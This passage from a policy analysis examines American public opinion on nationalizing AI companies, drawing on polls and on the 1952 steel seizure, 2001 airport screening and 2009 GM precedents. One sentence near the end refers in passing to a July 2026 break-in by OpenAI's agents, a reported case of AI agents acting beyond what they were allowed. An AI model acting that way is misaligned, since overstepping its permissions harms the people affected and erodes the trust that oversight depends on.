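Support may also fall when people hear an argument against big government. In the same survey, 77% backed a team of government AI experts. When the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator offered private contractors as an alternative and mentioned the view that government was "already too big and bloated", support fell to 62% overall, from 65% to 44% among Republicans and from 86% to 82% among Democrats. Opponents of public ownership would presumably make the same argument, so Republican support for the stock transfer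 could fall in a real campaign.

Concern about the companies' power remained widespread in 2026. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of about 1,200 adults in which 71% agreed with that view and 68% supported using existing antitrust laws against tech companies. An association of smaller tech companies, which could gain from such action, commissioned the poll. Antitrust action doesn't always lead to a break-up, so the poll doesn't measure whether support for break-ups has changed since 2023.

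### Polls on nationalization

The closest thing to a poll on nationalization covers only Democratic voters. In September 2026, the Center for Strategic Politics surveyed them for the People's Policy Project about "public ownership and operation" of several industries. Large majorities supported it for health care and the electrical grid, and a slight majority supported it for railroads. The People's Policy Project reports that far more supported it for AI than opposed it, but doesn't say that supporters were a majority. Support among all voters would probably be lower, since Democrats favoured the stock transfer in Verasight's poll more than any other party did.

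The People's Policy Project nevertheless concludes that a leading government role in AI "appears overwhelmingly popular". That conclusion depends partly on Verasight's result, which was about owning shares, not running companies. The Project also uses Democrats' answers to judge what could win a Democratic primary. That is reasonable, but those answers are little guide to opinion in the rest of the country.

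According to the People's Policy Project, few polls ask directly about nationalization because each extra question costs money and pollsters focus on subjects that already matter to voters. In a January 2026 survey by Blue Rose Research (2026), AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance, although its importance had risen the most. Many people may therefore not have considered who should own AI companies before being asked.

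Without a poll, people with different aims can make confident claims about what the public wants. Lichtenberg reports that Alex Karp, head of the data-analysis company Palantir, told other technology executives that "we're going to be nationalized". The polling firm Cygnal argues in *How Socialism & Negative Emotions Are Driving the Election and Trump Defection* that voters who like socialism "are not asking for government ownership of the economy". Neither claim is good evidence of public opinion on AI companies, because Karp was warning his industry and Cygnal was interpreting answers about socialism in general.

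### From a dividend to a security takeover

Respondents to Verasight's survey could support the stock transfer to a public fund purely for the money. Verasight's chief executive, Benjamin Leff, told CNBC that the public sees such funds as a way to distribute the gains from AI, according to Financial Express. Support for a fund doesn't show support for a takeover by the Department of War or an intelligence agency, which might run an AI company's systems in secret, use them for military purposes and pay the public nothing.

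Even Sanders's full bill would be quite different from a security takeover, because only one of the seven commissioners would represent public safety or national security, and the commission would have to publish its votes at least quarterly. Polls have also found that most people oppose requiring AI companies to give the military unrestricted access to their systems, which is less drastic than putting the military in charge of the companies.

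Supporters of a takeover can point out that many Americans would accept both public ownership and government authority over AI companies. In Verasight's survey, 69% of the people who didn't see Sanders's name supported the stock transfer, and 81% of the whole sample wanted the federal government to be able to block risky AI systems. If the 81% also applied to the first group, at least half of that group supported both (69 + 81 − 100 = 50). AIPI found that 71% thought keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving the country's strategic advantage mattered more than giving developers freedom to innovate. Many of those people might agree to a takeover if officials presented it as the only way to protect a dangerous model from China.

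These results suggest that respect for private property might not stop many Americans from accepting a takeover, but they don't show that people would trust a security agency to run the company. Officials who run an AI company can decide what models it builds and whom to use them against, which is more power than being able to block a model's release. People may also support both public ownership and government safety powers because they expect different bodies to hold them. If one agency owned an AI company and judged whether its models were safe, it would be checking its own work, and people distrust AI companies partly because they do the same.

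## Could a government nationalize AI companies against public opinion?

An American government could probably take over an AI company without majority support, but it would need legal authority and the company's cooperation. In June 2009, most Americans disapproved of the government becoming the majority owner of General Motors, but the company was bankrupt and needed the money, and the rescue went ahead. President Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 was also unpopular. No law authorised it, the steel companies fought it, and the Supreme Court ended it after eight weeks.

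### How opinion can stop a takeover

Voters can punish a takeover at the next election, but that may be years away. The threat is weaker for a second-term president such as Trump, who can't run again, although members of his party in Congress can still lose their seats. Neither the steel seizure nor the GM rescue clearly decided an election. In *The Steel Seizure Case*, Devins and Fisher attribute Dwight Eisenhower's landslide in 1952 largely to discontent with the Korean War. Barack Obama won re-election three years after his government took over GM.

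Congress can block a takeover that needs a new law or a lot of money. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and Sanders values his proposed fund at $7 trillion, 140 times the $50 billion the government invested in GM. His bill would avoid paying for the stock by taking it as a tax, but Congress would still have to pass it.

Courts can reverse a takeover, but they don't always side with the public. More Americans backed Anthropic than the Pentagon in their dispute, but an appeals court upheld one of the Pentagon's two designations. But a court that blocked a president's seizure of an AI company would probably have public support. In 2026, the Marquette Law School Poll found that a majority supported the Supreme Court's ruling against Trump's tariffs. In another Marquette survey that year, 69% said Congress had given the president too much power.

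Managers and staff can also refuse to cooperate. In April 1944, after the mail-order company Montgomery Ward ignored an order to recognise a union, 30 soldiers marched into its Chicago headquarters to enforce a federal takeover, according to ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952*. But soldiers can't make AI researchers invent anything, and the researchers can find other jobs. The views of a few thousand employees may therefore matter more than those of the general public.

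### How often policy follows the public

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared the influence of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups on federal policy. Gilens and Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a specific change, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people with a median income and among people at the 90th percentile, whose households earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. They measured the balance of powerful interest groups as ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1), where F and O are the numbers of groups in favour and opposed, counting a group with only a mild preference as half. The logarithms make each additional group on a side count for less than the one before.

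When considered alone, average citizens' support for a policy change predicted whether it would be adopted. But when Gilens and Page included average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups in one model, the effect of average citizens fell almost to zero. The coefficient for average citizens was 0.03, with a standard error of 0.08, compared with 0.76 for affluent citizens and 0.56 for interest groups. In the model, a change had about an 18% chance of adoption if one in five affluent citizens favoured it and a 45% chance if four in five did. The chance was 16% if five interest groups strongly opposed the change and none favoured it.

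Critics of the study have focused on how often average and affluent citizens agree. Their preferences had a correlation of 0.78, which makes it hard to separate the two groups' influence. Average citizens also often get what they want because of this overlap, even if richer people's support is the reason. The model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so it is a poor guide to any single policy.

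In the same study, narrow majorities in favour of a change got it only about 30% of the time, and majorities of 80% got it about 43% of the time. These figures are more useful here because they don't require separating anyone's influence. Change is difficult in the American system because either chamber of Congress can block a bill and the president can veto it. Even if the 69% support for a stock transfer in Verasight's poll is accurate, Congress would therefore be more likely to reject or ignore the idea than to adopt it. After a takeover, the same obstacles could protect government ownership, because Congress would have to pass a law to reverse it.

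Opinion may also matter more when people are paying attention. Gilens and Page cite the political scientist E.E. Schattschneider's suggestion that business groups tend to prevail over ordinary citizens when an issue gets little attention. Their data can't test this well because pollsters seldom ask about obscure policies, but recent government investments fit the idea. Lichtenberg cites a Cato Institute estimate that the Trump administration holds stakes in roughly 20 private companies, although few voters in CNBC's poll considered federal ownership of companies appropriate. Many voters have probably never heard of some of these companies, such as the mineral firm MP Materials. Seizing OpenAI would be front-page news, so a president would find it harder to ignore public opposition.

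### The steel mills in 1952

On April 8, 1952, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In his *Radio and Television Address to the American People* (1952), he warned that without steel the country would have to stop making shells and bombs for its soldiers. Only 35% of Americans approved of the seizure, according to Gallup's history of its polls.

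Truman was already very unpopular, so some people may have disapproved of the seizure because they disliked him. His approval rating had fallen to 22%, the lowest Gallup had then recorded for any president. Slate dates his low point to February 1952, two months before the seizure.

Truman also had trouble convincing the country that there was an emergency. Devins and Fisher note that he could have used the Taft-Hartley Act, a labour law, to delay the strike without seizing anything, but he considered this unfair to the workers. Much of the press accused him of taking the union's side. When a reporter asked whether he could also seize newspapers and radio stations, Truman replied that a president must do whatever is best for the country. A government lawyer then told Judge David Pine that the only limits on a president's power were elections and impeachment.

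Pine ruled against the seizure on April 29, and the Supreme Court agreed on June 2. William Rehnquist, a law clerk at the Court in 1952 and later its chief justice, had expected Truman to win. He eventually concluded that public opinion "had a considerable influence on the Court".

Public opinion therefore probably hindered Truman, but there is no way to prove it from the polls. Devins and Fisher report that growing disapproval of the seizure was tied to Pine's ruling, so the courts and the public influenced each other. The justices also had strong legal reasons to rule against Truman, since Congress had neither declared war nor authorised the seizure. Still, Devins and Fisher think judges might have avoided the issue if it had arisen in late 1950 or early 1951, when Congress and the public supported the war.

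After the ruling, the government returned the mills to their owners, and the workers went on strike for nearly eight weeks, according to the reference article *Steel Seizure Case*.

### Airport screening in 2001

The attacks of September 11, 2001 produced a large majority for federal control of airport security within weeks. Gallup's *Americans Want Tighter Airport Security at Any Cost*, which draws on polls by several firms, reports that 77% favoured federal control. Support was 63% if the Army or National Guard would be in charge.

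The public was much less certain that the screeners should work for the government. Ipsos' *Public Divided on Whether Security Workers at Airports Should Be Employees* (2001) reports an October 26 to 28 poll in which 722 adults chose between federal employees and private employees trained and supervised by the government. Private employees got 49% and federal employees 44%, a gap that could be due to chance. Many people who said yes when asked only about a federal takeover may simply have wanted the government to take responsibility.

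The Senate voted unanimously for federal airport screeners on October 11, according to The Dubya Report, a website critical of President George W. Bush. Bush and the House wanted private contractors instead. Brookings attributes the administration's position to a civil service that was slow to hire and weak at firing and training people. The law that passed on November 19, ten weeks after the attacks, required federal screeners but let airports return to contractors later, according to *Zogby Poll Says 69% of Voters Feel Safer with Federal TSA Workforce* by AFGE, a union of federal employees.

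Public opinion helped this takeover by making it politically difficult to leave airport security as it was. It doesn't explain why Congress chose federal employees over supervised contractors, since the public was split on that choice. The case is only a partial precedent for AI, because the government took over a job companies had been doing, not the companies themselves.

### General Motors in 2009

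The 2008 financial crisis left GM and Chrysler close to bankruptcy. Bush lent the car industry $17.4 billion late that year, according to The Hill, and Obama's government later became GM's majority owner. Public support was weak from the start. The first three rows of the table come from Gallup's *Americans Continue to Oppose GM, Chrysler Loans*, the fourth from Fox News (2009) and the last two from Pew Research Center (2012).

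| Date | Subject of the question | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | Government aid to the carmakers | 47% | 49% |
| February 2009 | Government aid to the carmakers | 41% | 58% |
| February 2009 | More loans to GM and Chrysler | 25% | 72% |
| June 2009 | The takeover and majority stake in GM | 38% | 58% |
| October 2009 | Whether the loans were good for the economy | 37% | 54% |
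| February 2012 | Whether the loans were good for the economy | 56% | 38% |

Gallup's *Most Disapprove of Majority Government Ownership of GM* reports a similar result from June 9–10, 2009. Of 1,007 adults, 55% disapproved of the government's investment. Disapproval was 78% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats. Even in the Midwest, the traditional home of the car industry, more people disapproved than approved.

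Public opposition did not stop the government from taking over GM. The government used money from the Troubled Asset Relief Program, which Congress had already approved for the financial crisis, so it didn't need a new vote that might fail. GM had asked for help and had little choice about the terms. Officials said they did not expect to take part in the company's day-to-day operations (PBS, 2009), although they had already made GM replace its chief executive. Public opinion may have encouraged this restraint, but the polls can't show whether it did.

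### What supporters and opponents say about consent

Supporters of public stakes in AI companies tend to describe the public as a partner. According to Lichtenberg, Sanders's plan would give ordinary Americans voting rights and representation on company boards, and Trump said a stake would make people "a partnership in this revolution". But under Sanders's bill, a commission would vote the shares, not citizens.

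Opponents worry about the consequences of nationalization even if the public supports it. David Sacks warns that it could leave Americans with a system of social control like China's. Palantir's Alex Karp fears that the public may soon support nationalization. He told other executives that its supporters had momentum and that Americans sensed something dangerous in AI. He also urged companies to stop boasting that AI had let them dismiss workers, so he evidently thinks they can still influence public opinion.

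None of these four gives evidence about what the public would accept in practice. Sargent and colleagues address consent more directly, arguing that people who want oversight but distrust the institution providing it may resist even a technically sound system.

### Would distrust make nationalization unworkable?

Most Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, so one could argue that it couldn't take over an AI company and run it successfully. Members of Congress would be afraid to vote for the takeover, judges would feel safe blocking it, and staff would leave.

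The GM rescue is good evidence against the strongest version of this argument, since the government took control despite clear public opposition. But GM could not survive without government money, which gave its managers and workers a reason to cooperate. AI companies don't depend on government money in this way. Lichtenberg reports that in May 2026 Anthropic had annualized revenue of nearly $47 billion and was heading for its first profitable quarter. OpenAI expected a large loss for the year, but it can refuse government money as long as private investors are willing to cover its losses.

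The steel seizure fits the argument better. Truman was unpopular, and he took over healthy companies that didn't want his help and immediately sued. But distrust was only one of his problems. He might have won in court despite the polls if a law had authorised the seizure.

Airport screening is evidence that doubts about the government's ability don't always prevent a takeover. The Bush administration doubted that civil servants could do the job well, but Congress gave it to them anyway. By February 2002, 71% of Americans expected the federal government to improve airport security, according to Gallup.

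Distrust would probably do the most damage if the government seized a profitable AI company and needed its researchers to keep working. It would matter much less if a company asked the government for money, or if the government bought shares and left the managers in charge.

### Could a crisis create a majority?

People could also come to support nationalization quickly. Most Americans distrust AI companies, many know little about them, and a disaster could persuade people that the government had to take over. The takeover of airport screening is the best evidence for this. Truman's takeover during a war and the GM takeover during a financial crisis are evidence against it, because neither had majority support at the time.

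One likely reason is that people blamed airport security for the September 11 attacks. In a mid-September Gallup poll, 49% gave it a great deal of the blame, compared with 22% for the CIA and 18% for the FBI, so federal control looked like a way to fix the failure. The GM rescue could instead look like a reward for a failed company, and newspapers treated the steel dispute as a quarrel over wages.

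An AI disaster would be more like September 11 if people blamed the AI companies and thought the government would have prevented it. They might just as easily blame criminals who used AI, or officials who had failed to regulate it. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents did not measurably change whom Americans trust to control AI, but that is weak evidence of how people would react to an incident that killed someone.

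Low familiarity with AI companies could make public opinion shift faster, but not necessarily towards nationalization. In 2009, 80% of Americans correctly told Gallup that GM had declared bankruptcy, so most knew at least something about the company. Only 51% of Verasight's respondents had heard of Claude. People who know little about AI companies may quickly accept a president's explanation of a crisis, or that of a judge who rules against him. Pine's 1952 ruling led newspapers to question whether there was an emergency.

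Even if most people supported federal action, most might not support nationalization. The Ipsos poll suggests that after a disaster many people would accept private companies under strict government supervision if offered that choice. The 14-point drop in support for a takeover by the Army or National Guard also matters because a president who seized an AI company in an emergency might well put the Department of War in charge.

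### Would the support last?

Support gained in a crisis can disappear quickly. In mid-September 2008, 57% of Americans thought the government was right to make large loans to banks. By February 2012, 39% thought so and 52% thought it had been wrong. Pew Research Center found little change over the last two years of that period, so most of the drop must have happened before 2010.

The change of president may have contributed. Bush had approved the bank loans, but Obama was in office in 2012, when 75% of Republicans considered them wrong and 59% of Democrats considered them right. This fits the party-in-power effect. But without party figures from 2008, it's impossible to tell which party's supporters changed their minds.

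Opinion of the car loans moved in the opposite direction. Between October 2009 and February 2012, the share who thought they had been good for the economy rose by 21 points among both Republicans and independents, and by 19 among Democrats. Obama was in office throughout, so a change of president can't explain the rise. The most likely reason is that the carmakers recovered. Still, people opposed further money for the car industry by 70% to 30% in a 2012 Harris poll, according to the Associated Press.

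Federal airport screening remained popular for longer. In a December 2008 report from the Partnership for Public Service and Gallup Consulting, 70% rated the government's performance on airport security as good or excellent, according to *News & Happenings* (2008). In a later Gallup survey, during Obama's presidency, a majority thought the screening agency was doing a good job, although most considered it only somewhat effective or not effective, according to Security Magazine. These polls asked about performance, not whether screeners should be federal employees, so they don't show whether support stayed at the original 77%. But the system continued under a new president without losing public approval. The Senate's unanimous vote in 2001 probably helped, because neither party could easily blame the other for it.

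Seizing an AI company would probably start with much less public agreement. In ITIF's poll, most Republicans favoured using emergency laws to make AI companies comply, while most Democrats opposed it. If Trump seized a company and a Democrat succeeded him in 2029, many supporters and opponents might swap sides, leaving national support about the same.
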